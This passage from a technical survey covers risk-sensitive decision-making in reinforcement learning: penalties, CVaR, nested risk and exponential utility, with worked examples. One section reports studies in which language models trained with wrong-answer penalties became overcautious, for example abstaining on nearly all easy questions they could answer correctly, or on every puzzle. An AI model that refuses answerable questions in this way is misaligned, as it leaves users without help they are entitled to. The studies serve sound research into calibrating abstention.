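Suppose that a penalty of 20 fully accounts for the harm of a failure on Route A, and that the owner wants the highest average return. Route A is then the right choice. To be careful, one designer raises the penalty to 28, which lowers Route A's mean score to 6.2. Another leaves the penalty at 20 but ranks the routes by CVaR at 0.8, which gives Route A a score of 6.25. Either change alone leaves Route A ahead of Route B, which scores 6. Together they lower Route A's score to 5.25, so the robot switches to Route B and earns 1 less per trip on average.

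The loss of future reward is easier to overlook. When a failure destroys the robot, the robot's value estimates already account for the 114 it would have earned from later deliveries. A designer who also includes those deliveries in the penalty counts their loss twice. The designer should use the reward to describe how bad an outcome is, and use a risk measure only if the owner would accept a lower average for protection against bad outcomes.

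In *MiniHedgemony*, a student project at Stanford, Wang and Soatto trained pairs of agents on a simplified version of a defence-planning game from the research organisation RAND. Each game lasts 20 turns, and both players divide limited resources while preparing for an uncertain future. Under the game's own scoring, later versions of the agents consistently beat earlier ones over about 50 generations. Wang and Soatto then tried penalising unfavourable outcomes more heavily and, separately, penalising actions. The agents became passive, and many games ran out of time without a decisive result.

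Wang and Soatto suggest that the game already rewarded hedging, so the extra penalties counted caution twice. This is plausible, but they didn't test it against other explanations. The modified agents never passed the project's check that later versions beat earlier ones, so unstable training may also have contributed.

### The same rule for a language model

A language model that can either answer a question or reply "I don't know" faces a one-step version of the robot's choice. Suppose that it scores +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. (This λ is a penalty, unrelated to the coefficient in exponential utility.) If the model is wrong with probability p, answering has an average score of (1 − p) − λp. It should therefore answer only when its probability of being right, 1 − p, exceeds

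λ/(1 + λ).

This is the break-even rule with a gain of 1, a loss of λ and a safe return of 0. The break-even confidence is 50% when the penalty λ is 1 and about 91% when it is 10. He, He and colleagues (2026) apply the rule in reverse in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They start from the confidence t that a user requires and set the penalty to t/(1 − t), which is 9 when t is 90%.

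Ordinary training gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score (λ = 0), so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Telling the model about a penalty after training may have little effect. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, stated penalties of up to 100 in the prompts of 11 leading models of the time. The models almost never abstained on school mathematics problems and never did on medical exam questions. Some models abstained more on graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% at the highest penalty.

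Mohamadi and colleagues then added the penalty to training. They trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on competition mathematics with different values of λ, and sampled 16 responses to each of 2,538 test problems.

| Penalty λ | Confidence required | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
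| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 loses about 0.2 correct answers for each error avoided, partly because the model also produces fewer malformed answers, which count as errors. Raising it from 5 to 10 loses about 7.6 correct answers for each error avoided. That trade is worthwhile if an error does as much harm as 10 correct answers do good, but not if it does only as much harm as 5 do good.

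Training with a penalty that is too high or too low can substantially reduce a model's score. When errors deduct nothing, the model trained with a λ of 10 scores 0.64 per problem, compared with 0.89 for the model trained without a penalty. When each error deducts 10 points, the cautious model scores 0.39 and the other scores −0.20.

The cautious model also abstains on many problems that it could probably solve. On 878 problems it abstained at least half the time, and the model trained without a penalty answered 75% of those correctly. Even so, with a penalty of 10, answering all of them would score about −1.7 per problem. A model that could tell which of its answers were more than 91% likely to be right would score higher than either model.

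On harder questions, the same penalties leave the model with little use. Mohamadi and colleagues trained another small model on medical questions, which it answered correctly only half the time without a penalty. With a λ of 1, it answered 32% correctly and 22% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. With a λ of 5 it abstained on 93%, and with a λ of 10 on nearly all. Abstaining on nearly all of them roughly follows the rule, since none of the medical models was more than 87% accurate when it answered.

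In their logic puzzles, the model trained with an error penalty (λ) of 20 was too cautious even for that penalty. It abstained on every puzzle and so scored 0, while the model trained with a λ of 10 scored 0.56 per puzzle under the same penalty of 20.

### Same penalty, different caution

Other researchers have used a penalty of 1 on factual questions. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions from CRAG, with retrieved documents to consult. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used NaturalQuestions, which contains questions that people typed into a search engine. Both compared training with this penalty to ordinary training, in which abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer. The last column gives the average score, in percentage points, with a penalty of 1 for each error.

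| Test and model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG, Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% | 20.8 |
| CRAG, Llama-3.1-8B | λ = 1 | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 37.2 |
| NaturalQuestions, Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 |
| NaturalQuestions, Llama-3.1-8B | λ = 1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 |
| NaturalQuestions, Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% | −26.0 |
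| NaturalQuestions, Qwen2.5-7B | λ = 1 | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% | 6.8 |

The penalty improved the score in all three comparisons, but it lowered the share of correct answers by 4 to 25 percentage points. The results also depend on the training run. Wei and colleagues report that their version of Llama abstained on 25% of questions in NaturalQuestions without retrieval, less than half the rate Gao and colleagues found with the same reward.

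Gao and colleagues consider the penalised models too cautious. Their alternative rewards abstention only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. It raised Qwen's correct answers from 11.9% to 26.3%, but also its errors from 5.1% to 24.2%. With a penalty of 1 per error, Qwen's score falls from 6.8 to 2.1. The alternative does better on their own measure of reliability, which weighs errors and abstentions differently. Whether the penalised Qwen model was too cautious in abstaining on 83% of questions therefore depends on how heavily errors are weighted. For Llama, the alternative was better on both measures.

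The confidence at which answering and abstaining are equally good depends on the rewards and penalties, not on the difficulty of the question. *TIAR* (2026) objects that a penalty of 1 fixes this threshold at 50% however hard the questions are, and proposes a reward for abstaining that rises as the model's success rate on a question falls. The threshold is still 50% under this reward, so the change only strengthens the training signal.

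### Why trained models miss the threshold

The rule describes what a model should do if it knows its chances and maximises its score, but training may not produce such a model. Wei and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both use group relative policy optimization, a method that samples several responses to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each difference from the average by the group's standard deviation, which can cancel the effect of the penalty's size.

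Suppose a group contains six wrong answers, each penalized by λ, and two abstentions, which score 0. The abstentions beat the group's average reward by 0.75 when λ is 1 and by 7.5 when λ is 10, but dividing by the group's standard deviation gives 1.73 in both cases. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that, once a model rarely answers, this division makes every penalty act like a penalty of 1. A designer who sets λ to 4.5 wants the model to answer only when its confidence is above 82%, but training then pushes it to answer whenever its confidence is above 50%.

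He and colleagues removed the division and trained a single model to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy when answering rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the highest target. Mohamadi and colleagues had also left out the division in an earlier attempt, but abstention varied by only 8 percentage points, so there must be other obstacles.

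A model can learn to abstain on questions it knows. Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of answering 500 held-out easy questions fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer them, it was still right at least 94% of the time. The model kept answering the easy questions when the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard ones, which shows that the hard questions caused the abstention.

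The collapse occurs because the same parameters control abstention on hard and easy questions, so learning to abstain on hard ones makes the model abstain on easy ones too. Once it almost never answers, it gets almost no evidence that answering would be rewarded. Che and colleagues avoid this by making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, with the user applying the threshold only afterwards. In their tests, this raised the share of questions answered from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy from 43% to 69%.

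The break-even point can also move during training, because practice makes the risky action more likely to succeed. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) gave models a choice between a claim that earned a guaranteed reward and an attempt that earned a reward only if a checker accepted the model's evidence. The break-even rule predicts that models will keep making attempts if the success rate times the reward for success exceeds the guaranteed reward. In seven test conditions, including one where the guaranteed reward was for saying "I don't know", no run that started above this threshold ended with the model abandoning its attempts.

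In a logic task where attempts initially earned 95% of the sure payment on average, all four models at first made fewer attempts, but then improved enough to make attempts worthwhile. In four control runs, attempts paid out at random with the same average, so improving brought no extra reward, and all four models settled for the sure payment. A penalty based on a learner's initial failure rate can therefore be too high if the learner would improve with practice.

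## Theory of repeated decisions: how caution compounds

Most controllers make many decisions in an episode, so a designer who has picked a risk measure must also decide where to apply it. Static risk applies the measure once, to the total return of the episode. Nested risk applies it at every step, to that step's result plus the risk already calculated for later steps. A setting that produces moderate caution under static risk can produce extreme caution under nested risk.

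### Three junctions

Suppose that the delivery robot has to cross three junctions. Each delays it with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and each delay costs 1. The total cost is 0 on 72.9% of trips, 1 on 24.3%, 2 on 2.7% and 3 on 0.1%. The worst 10% of trips include all those that cost 2 or 3 and some of those that cost 1, so the static CVaR at 0.1 is

(0.001 × 3 + 0.027 × 2 + 0.072 × 1)/0.1 = 1.29.

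The nested calculation starts at the last junction and works backwards:

nested risk now = CVaR(cost of the next step + nested risk after that step).

At the last junction the worst 10% of outcomes are exactly the delays, so the risk is 1. At the second junction the worst 10% are again the delays, so the risk is 1 + 1 = 2, and at the first junction it is 3. The robot therefore plans as if it will meet three delays, which happens on one trip in a thousand.

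If a detour always costs 2, a robot that minimises static CVaR crosses the junctions, while one that minimises nested CVaR takes the detour. The detour raises the mean cost from 0.3 to 2, the median from 0 to 2, and the average over the worst tenth of trips from 1.29 to 2. It lowers the cost only for the one trip in a thousand that would have had three delays.

The gap widens with the number of steps. For ten junctions, the static CVaR is about 2.85, while the nested CVaR is 10, which corresponds to a delay at every junction and has a probability of one in ten billion. Under nested CVaR, the imaginary opponent who changes the probabilities can apply the full factor of 10 at every junction, instead of having to spread it over the whole trip. Over three junctions, the factors multiply to 1,000, which is enough to make three delays certain.

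Caution also compounds at milder settings. Rigter gives an example with two steps, each with two equally likely results. The two highest of the four possible final costs are 2 and 4. At a level of 0.5, the static CVaR is 3 and the nested CVaR is 4. After ten such steps, the nested CVaR can depend on a single sequence of events out of 1,024.

A designer could compensate by choosing a milder level for each step. A level of about 0.23 per junction gives a nested risk of 1.29 for three junctions, but matching the static figure for ten junctions takes a level of about 0.35. The right level depends on the episode's length and the distribution of costs, so there is no standard correction.

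### Plans that look wrong halfway

Static risk usually matches what an owner cares about, which is how badly whole trips turn out. But it is time-inconsistent, so a plan that is best at the start may no longer look best later. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) defines consistency by comparing two plans with identical costs up to some later time. If one is sure to be at least as good as the other from then on, it must also be at least as good now.

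Gagne and Dayan illustrate the problem with a two-stage task. At the start, an agent can accept a guaranteed return of −4 or go right. Going right returns 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a halfway state, where the agent chooses between a guaranteed 0 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1.

| Plan for the halfway state | CVaR at 0.1, from the start | CVaR at 0.1, from the halfway state |
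|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble | 0.7 | −2 |

Measured from the start, the worst tenth of episodes are exactly those that reach the halfway state, so only the average return there matters. The gamble's average is 0.7. Once the agent reaches that state, however, the worst tenth of the remaining outcomes are all losses of 2.

Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of handling this conflict. A fixed agent applies the level 0.1 in every state, so it initially plans to gamble and later abandons the plan. A precommitted agent keeps to its original plan by adjusting its level after each event. At the halfway state its level rises from 0.1 to 1, so it acts on the plain average. A precommitted agent becomes less cautious after bad luck and more cautious after good luck, which Gagne and Dayan describe as justifying a form of gambler's fallacy.

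An agent that optimizes nested CVaR takes the sure 0 and never reverses that choice, but its static CVaR is 0 instead of 0.7. Coache and colleagues use the same numbers as costs and show that nested CVaR leads to this choice at any level of 0.3 or below.

The nested agent does much worse when Gagne and Dayan add a rare bad outcome. Both actions at the halfway state now carry a 10% chance of starting a chain of events that can end in a return of −5. The chance of that ending is one in 1,000 from the halfway state and one in 10,000 from the start. But the bad branch has a probability of 10% at each stage, so nested CVaR at level 0.1 counts only that branch each time and values going right at −5. The agent therefore takes the sure −4. Going right and then choosing the safer action would have given a mean return of about 1.8 and a static CVaR of about −0.005.

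In a small grid world, the three agents also behave differently at a level of 0.18. Reaching the goal on the right gives a reward of 3, quitting on the left gives −2, and falling into lava at the bottom gives −15. Moving towards the goal carries twice the risk of slipping downwards. The precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, while the nested agent quits at once. The fixed agent sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips, so it can risk the lava and still end up quitting. At much higher or lower levels, the three behave more alike.

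Neither static nor nested risk is right for every user. An owner who judges a fleet by its worst tenth of trips should want the gamble at the halfway state, but a passenger who boards there would see a supposedly cautious machine risk an avoidable loss. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) describes static measures as easier to interpret, and nested ones as convenient for step-by-step computation but typically hard to interpret.

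Rojas and Lee also argue that neither static nor nested measures suit an agent that keeps learning indefinitely. A static measure either ignores everything after a fixed time or needs unlimited memory. They object that the consistency of nested measures prevents new observations from changing which outcome counts as riskier. This objection is less convincing, because consistency restricts the earlier ranking only when one outcome is at least as good as the other in every later state. If the better outcome depends on the state, the agent can still respond to what it observes.

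### The best choice at each state can make a bad plan

A distributional learner can settle on a bad plan even if it picks the action with the best CVaR at each state, both in training and in use. Zhou, Liu and colleagues show this in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) with an example of two successive decisions. Each time, the agent can take a sure −5 or a gamble that returns 100 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1.

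Gambling twice returns 200 on 81% of episodes, 90 on 18% and −20 on 1%. The CVaR at 0.1 is

(0.01 × (−20) + 0.09 × 90)/0.1 = 79.

(The paper's table prints 7.9, which is the sum before the division by 0.1.)

A learner that works state by state never finds this plan. At the second decision, the gamble has a CVaR of −10 and the sure option is worth −5, so the learner takes the sure option. At the first decision, the value of continuing is therefore −5. Gambling now would return 95 or −15 in total, with a CVaR of −15, while the sure option would return −10. The learner takes the sure option both times and ends every episode with −10, so its mean, median and CVaR are all −10. The plan it misses has a mean of 178, a median of 200 and a CVaR of 79, even though CVaR is the learner's objective.

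The rule fails because the worst tenth of whole episodes is not made up of the worst tenth of outcomes at each state. Nine in ten of those worst episodes contain one loss and one win, and still return 90. At the second decision, a learner that looks only ahead ignores the first result and treats another loss as the only outcome in the worst tenth. Averages don't have this problem, since the mean of a total is the sum of the means. Zhou and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind are not guaranteed to find the best policy unless the measure is the mean or a simple rescaling of it.

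### Remembering the reward so far

The usual repair adds the reward collected so far to the state. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call this quantity the stock and credit Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott with introducing it for CVaR in 2011. After each reward,

new stock = (old stock + reward)/γ.

Without discounting, the stock is a running total. With discounting, the division by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones.

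The repair uses a formula for CVaR: a target v minus 1/α times the average shortfall below v. Once the designer fixes v, the controller only has to minimise the average shortfall of the final total. Because this is an ordinary average, the designer can solve the problem backwards one step at a time, provided that the controller keeps track of how much it has already earned. The designer repeats this for different targets and keeps the solution with the highest CVaR.

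Suppose the target is 8 and the last decision is between a sure 3 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.9 and −3 with probability 0.1. A robot that has earned 6 takes the sure 3, which guarantees that it reaches the target. A robot that has earned only 2 would finish 3 short with the sure option but only 0.9 short on average with the gamble, so it gambles. A robot that has earned 12 will meet the target either way, so it can choose the gamble for its higher mean. All three face the same choice in the same place, so a policy that ignores past earnings would have to treat them alike.

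The method also finds the best plan in Gagne and Dayan's original task. With a target of 1, the sure option at the halfway state always falls short by 1, while the gamble falls short by 3 one time in ten, or 0.3 on average, so the agent gambles, as it planned to at the start.

Ávila Pires and colleagues show that policies based on the state and the stock can be optimal for CVaR, so the controller need not remember the full history. Zhou and colleagues' algorithm conditions on the full history and works for a wider family of risk measures. Ávila Pires and colleagues prefer to avoid full histories because learning policies from them can be intractable. Tracking the stock still makes learning harder, since the controller must learn what to do for every combination of state and past earnings.

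The extra memory lets the controller find and follow the plan that was best at the start, but the result is still a precommitment, as Smith and Chapman (2021) note in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*. A user who reassesses the risk halfway through may want a different plan.

### Static and nested agents in a hedging task

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (Zhang and Godin, 2026) compared the two approaches over 252 daily decisions. The agents sell a one-year option on a basket of four bank shares for about $12. If the basket ends above an agreed price, the seller pays the difference. To offset that possible loss, a neural network decides each day how many of the shares to hold. The simulated market follows ten years of price data, and each trade costs 0.1% of its value.

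A static agent minimised the CVaR of the total loss at the end of the year. Six versions of a nested agent, which Zhang and Godin call dynamic, minimised CVaR at every daily step, each with a different training penalty. In the main comparison, CVaR was calculated over the worst 5% of outcomes for all the agents. Zhang and Godin then tested them on 10,000 simulated price paths, both for the full year and for shorter options.

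| Result, in dollars | Static agent | Nested agents |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit, full year | 0.22 | about −1.1 |
| Standard deviation of profit, full year | 2.6 | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Average loss in the worst 5%, full year | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| Average loss in the worst 5%, 10 months | 4.16 | 4.34 to 4.84 |
| Average loss in the worst 5%, 6 months | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| Average loss in the worst 5%, 2 months | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

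Over the full year, the nested agents had steadier results but a lower average profit and larger tail losses. Zhang and Godin explain that the static agent held more shares and used the extra return that shares tend to bring as a buffer against losses at the end. An agent that limits risk every day avoids this strategy because it makes wealth fluctuate more along the way.

The static agent also had smaller tail losses when the agents were trained to reduce losses in the worst 7.5% or 2.5% of outcomes. When the target was the worst 1%, four of the six nested versions did better than the static one, but Zhang and Godin suspect that training was unstable because so few samples fell in the tail. They also fixed the random seed, so the results don't show how much either method varies between training runs.

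The nested agents did better than the static agent on options of six months or less, but Zhang and Godin trained every agent on the one-year option and did not retrain the static agent for shorter ones. The comparison therefore shows that the nested agents transfer better to shorter options, but it does not show that they would beat a static agent trained on those options.

The nested risk figures are hard to use. In the main comparison, the version with a logarithmic penalty estimated a risk of $137 on a $12 option, about eight times the static agent's estimate of roughly $16 for the same option. Across all settings the ratio ranged from about 5 to 19, and it rose as the agents focused on rarer losses. Some estimates were also too low, because errors in a learned value estimate can build up from step to step. A separate calculation gave $150 for the logarithmic version, and $154 for another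 version that had estimated $108.

### Where exponential utility breaks down

Exponential utility avoids the conflict between static and nested risk when there is no discounting. The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so a controller can work backwards one step at a time and still obtain the score of the whole episode. With a coefficient λ of 1, each of the robot's three junctions adds about 0.16 to the score, and the static and nested calculations both give 0.48. Smith and Chapman list this computational simplicity among the reasons engineers adopted exponential utility. They trace its use in control to Ronald Howard and James Matheson in 1972, for systems with finitely many states, and to David Jacobson in 1973, for linear systems with quadratic costs.

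Whittle (1981) generalised Jacobson's work to controllers that have to estimate the state from imperfect measurements. For a cost C and a degree of risk aversion θ, the criterion in this tradition is equivalent to minimising

(2/θ) × ln E[exp(θC/2)],

where θ is twice the coefficient λ. (Whittle's own notation reverses the sign of θ.)

The criterion can become infinite. Let the cost be x², where x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². The average of exp(θx²/2) is then 1/√(1 − θσ²) as long as θσ² is below 1, so the score is

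−(1/θ) × ln(1 − θσ²).

With σ² equal to 1, the mean cost is 1. The score is 1.05 at a θ of 0.1, 1.39 at 0.5, 2.56 at 0.9 and 4.65 at 0.99. At a θ of 1 it is infinite, because the exponential weight on large errors grows as fast as their probability shrinks. CVaR in this example is about 4.4 at level 0.1 and stays finite at any level above zero.

A policy that keeps the variance at 1 is better than one that lets it reach 2. With θ at 0.4, the criterion gives them scores of about 1.3 and 4.0. Once θ reaches 0.5, the second policy's score is infinite, but the first still ranks as better. Once θ reaches 1, both scores are infinite and the criterion can no longer rank the policies. If no available policy can bring the variance below 1/θ, the controller has no basis for choosing any action.

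Repetition lowers the θ at which the score becomes infinite. Suppose that each step adds an independent normal disturbance with variance 1 to a robot's position error, and that the cost is the square of the final error. Without corrections, the variance after n steps is n, so the score is infinite once θ reaches 1/n. With a θ of 0.2, the score is finite for up to four steps and becomes infinite at the fifth.

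Moehle (2021), in *Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, uses the established name for this failure, neurotic breakdown, and describes Whittle's interpretation of risk-averse control as a game. The controller plans against an opponent who chooses the disturbance but pays a penalty for implausible choices. In the example with a single squared error, the opponent maximises

x² − x²/(θσ²).

When θσ² is below 1, the penalty outweighs the damage and the opponent does best with x = 0. When θσ² is above 1, a larger disturbance always adds more damage than penalty, so the worst case has no limit. Vitale (2013) reaches the same conclusion for discounted problems in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents* and calls optimisation in such cases "meaningless".

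Breakdown can occur only if costs can grow without limit. *On the Convergence of the Iterative Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Algorithm* (2019) notes that the criterion is well defined at any θ if the system's dynamics are bounded. In a system with several dimensions, the threshold depends on the direction in which disturbances raise the cost fastest.

This kind of caution can make a controller more active. In Vitale's model of monetary policy, a risk-averse central bank changes interest rates more aggressively than a risk-neutral one, which makes inflation less volatile. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) similarly reports that raising the exponential controller's θ in a simulated task kept the state closer to its target but required more control effort. A controller that instead limits risk through a constraint remained well behaved at every setting. With its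 risk weight at 0.5, it controlled the state about as well as the exponential controller did with θ at 0.006, and used less effort.

Below the breakdown point, the protection can come with little loss of performance. Moehle simulated a battery that supplies an uncertain demand for power, and found that a controller based on exponential utility reduced the risk of a very bad outcome with a negligible effect on average performance.

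## Small experiments with a known best policy

A cautious controller may get less reward than a risk-neutral one because of its caution or because it has learned badly. On a large task, these causes are hard to tell apart because nobody knows how well a perfect controller would do. On a small task, researchers can compute the best policy, or at least a simple reference, and measure how far the learned policy falls short of it.

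### Inspecting satellites

Abdin provides the most complete comparison of this kind. A spacecraft starts at one of five satellites and has 25 days to inspect as many of the other four as it can reach. A safe inspection always earns the satellite's value, which is between 1 and 4. A risky inspection, for example of a tumbling satellite, has an 85% chance of earning the value plus 2.5 and otherwise loses 8.

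For a satellite worth 2.5, a risky inspection earns 0.85 × 5 − 0.15 × 8 = 3.05 on average, compared with 2.5 for a safe one. The variance of the risky inspection is about 21.5, so if the planner subtracts 0.1 times the variance, its score falls to 0.9. With a weight of 0.3, the score is −3.4, which is worse than no inspection at all.

Abdin trained three planners at each weight of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and tested them on the same 4,000 simulated missions. Each mission has at most 24 possible orders of visits, so Abdin could list every order and compute the efficient frontier, which is the highest mean return possible at each level of variance. A mission loss is a total return below zero.

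| Planner | Mean | Variance | Frontier mean at that variance | Lower decile | Chance of a mission loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 7.01 | 34.0 | not reported | −1.99 | 13.1% |
| Weight 0 | 8.96 | 42.3 | 9.38 | −1.21 | 12.9% |
| Weight 0.1 | 7.84 | 28.7 | 8.22 | 0.02 | 10.0% |
| Weight 0.3 | 6.66 | 20.2 | 7.07 | 2.42 | 7.5% |

The highest mean that any policy can reach is 9.60, so the risk-neutral planner loses 0.64 to imperfect learning. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.3 lowers the mean by another 2.30. The frontier mean falls by almost the same amount, 2.31, between the two planners' variances, so the cautious planner's lower mean is due to the trade-off between mean and variance, not to worse learning.

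The most cautious planner earns less on average than random choice, which could be mistaken for a sign of failed training. But random choice has a much worse lower decile and leads to nearly twice as many mission losses. The worst result in 12,000 test missions was −14.8 for the most cautious planner, compared with −22.6 for the risk-neutral one.

Part of the lost return comes from shorter missions, as the average number of inspections fell from 2.99 to 2.52. Two of the four remaining satellites are risky at the start, so any mission that inspects three or more must include a risky inspection. The rules require the planner to continue while it can reach another satellite, but it can end a mission early by choosing long transfers that use up the budget. Abdin doesn't report the median, but notes that most of the lost return came from the upper part of the distribution, where successful risky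 inspections lie.

An operator who chooses the weight of 0.3 gives up about a quarter of the mean return to reduce mission losses by about 40%. This is a bad trade if the penalty of 8 already covers all the harm of a failed inspection and the operator wants the highest mean return.

### Why the frontier has a worse tail

The frontier policies have worse tails than the learned ones. The frontier policy with about the same variance as the weight-0.3 planner has a lower decile of −2.49 and an 11.6% chance of a mission loss. The one with variance near that of the weight-0.1 planner has a lower decile of −2.20 and a 14.2% chance of a mission loss, which is higher than with random choice.

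This is possible because the frontier is best only on mean and variance, and its variance pools all 4,000 missions. The pooled figure has two parts:

total variance = average variance within a mission + variance of the mean return between missions.

Returns can vary between missions without any risk, because some missions offer more valuable satellites within reach. Suppose that half of all missions guarantee a return of 12 and the rest guarantee 4. The pooled variance is 16, even though no mission involves any risk. A policy that deliberately collects only 8 on the richer missions lowers the variance to 4, but it also lowers the mean from 8 to 6 and doesn't prevent any losses.

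Abdin's planner instead penalises the variance of the return it predicts from its current state. Most of that variance comes from risky inspections, so the penalty steers the planner away from the outcomes that cause losses. The planner earns a few percent less than the frontier at the same variance, but it is the better planner for an operator who fears a lost mission.

### Bets and stock levels

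In *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Han, He and Liu (2026) computed the best policies for two small problems from the true probabilities, so learning errors do not affect the results. They compared policies that minimise the mean cost with policies that apply CVaR at every step, and reported each policy's choices but not its returns.

In the first problem, a player tosses ten coins that each land heads with probability 60%. The player sees the number of heads and can bet a dollar that the next count will be higher, bet that it will be lower, or abstain. A tie loses the bet. The policy with the highest mean payoff bets on a higher count after five or fewer heads, bets on a lower count after seven or more, and abstains only at six. The best policy under CVaR at 0.5 also abstains at five and seven.

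We can calculate from the odds that caution lowers the average winnings from about 35 cents a toss to 25 cents, and the share of tosses that lose money from 20% to 4%. The median winnings fall from a dollar to zero because the cautious player abstains on two tosses in three.

With CVaR at 0.2, Han and colleagues list a policy that bets only at zero or one head and at eight or more. This looks like an error, because a bet at eight heads loses about 17% of the time, while a bet at two heads, which the policy avoids, loses about 1%.

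In the second problem, a shop faces demand for 0 to 10 units per period, each number equally likely. Each order costs 3 whatever its size, each unsold unit costs 1 to store, and each unit of unmet demand costs 2. Under the policy with the best mean, the shop restocks to 8 units when it has 2 or fewer left. Under the policies with the best CVaR, it also restocks to 8, but does so at 4 or fewer units for CVaR at 0.5 and at 5 or fewer for CVaR at 0.2.

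Caution therefore makes the shop order sooner and the gambler do less, because its effect depends on which outcome is worst. *Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2021) describes a shop whose main danger is unsold stock, so the cautious policy there buys less.

Han and colleagues also trained learners on both problems for 2,000 steps, with 50 runs each. Their method reached the computed best policy, both for the mean and for CVaR at 0.5. Two robust methods, which plan for the worst plausible model of the world, did not reach the policy with the best mean. They were optimising a different objective, so more training would not have closed the gap. Without a known optimum, this result could be mistaken for slow learning.

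### When caution at every step defeats itself

A computed optimum can also show that a cautious policy does poorly at limiting the risk it was meant to limit. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (Marthe, Bounan and colleagues, 2025) studies a shop with room for 10 units over ten periods. It measures how often total profit would end at or below a quarter or a half of the best possible mean, as well as CVaR. Each entry in the table is for a policy chosen for that particular measure, except for the risk-neutral policy.

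| Policy | At or below a quarter, per million runs | At or below a half, per million runs | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 111 | 5,730 | 34.68 |
| Best of the exponential-utility policies | 13 | 3,260 | 35.56 |
| Risk measure applied at every step | 1,540 | 1,000,000 | 33.80 |
| Best policy that tracks past profit | 0.6 | 785 | not reported |

Compared with the risk-neutral policy, exponential utility makes a very poor result almost nine times less likely and raises CVaR by about 3%. Applying the risk measure at every step does worse than the risk-neutral policy on all three metrics. When the goal is to stay above half of the best mean, the resulting policy never does. Marthe and colleagues calculated these results from the known probabilities, so poor training can't explain them.

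The bottom row shows how much protection the shop loses when it can't take its past profit into account. Marthe and colleagues found a large gap here because profits vary in every period, so the distance to the target differs widely between runs. They report that the gap can become insignificant in tasks where rewards are rare.

The same failure occurs in a study of asset selling. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, a seller has ten periods to accept an offer. Offers range from 0 to 24, all equally likely, except that the first is always 5. The researchers trained their learner separately for the lower decile, the median and the 0.9 quantile of the sale price. In the best of three runs for each target, the lowest offer the policy would accept in the first period was 14 for the lower decile, 22 for the median and 24 for the 0.9 quantile. A risk-neutral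 seller, who maximises the mean, would accept 21 or more, so training for the median made the policy slightly less cautious than that.

For the policy trained on the lower decile, the researchers report only the loss in mean price. On a scale where the highest offer counts as 1, the loss totalled 229 over 2,000 episodes, or about 2.7 points of price per sale. UCBVI, an algorithm that learns to maximise the mean, lost 15.73, or about 0.2 points per sale. The researchers consider the lower-decile policy competitive because the next-best method lost 586.

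The paper doesn't report whether the lower decile improved, but the problem is simple enough to check. The planner in the experiment is a simplified version of the paper's exact method. In each period it compares the current offer with a slightly smoothed lower decile of the predicted price from waiting, and it keeps only one plan for each situation. Applied backwards with the true odds, this rule gives a minimum of 14 in the first period and a mean price 2.7 points below the best possible, both of which match the reported results.

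| Selling rule | Mean price | Median | Lower decile | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the mean | 20.7 | 22 | 17 | 12.1 |
| Wait for 19 or more until the last period | 20.4 | 21 | 19 | 10.5 |
| Compare lower deciles in every period | 18.0 | 18 | 13 | 11.8 |

The rule meant to raise the lower decile does worse than the rule that maximises the mean, on that measure and on the other three. It helps only further into the tail, reducing the share of sales that bring the seller less than 10 from 2.8% to about 0.5%.

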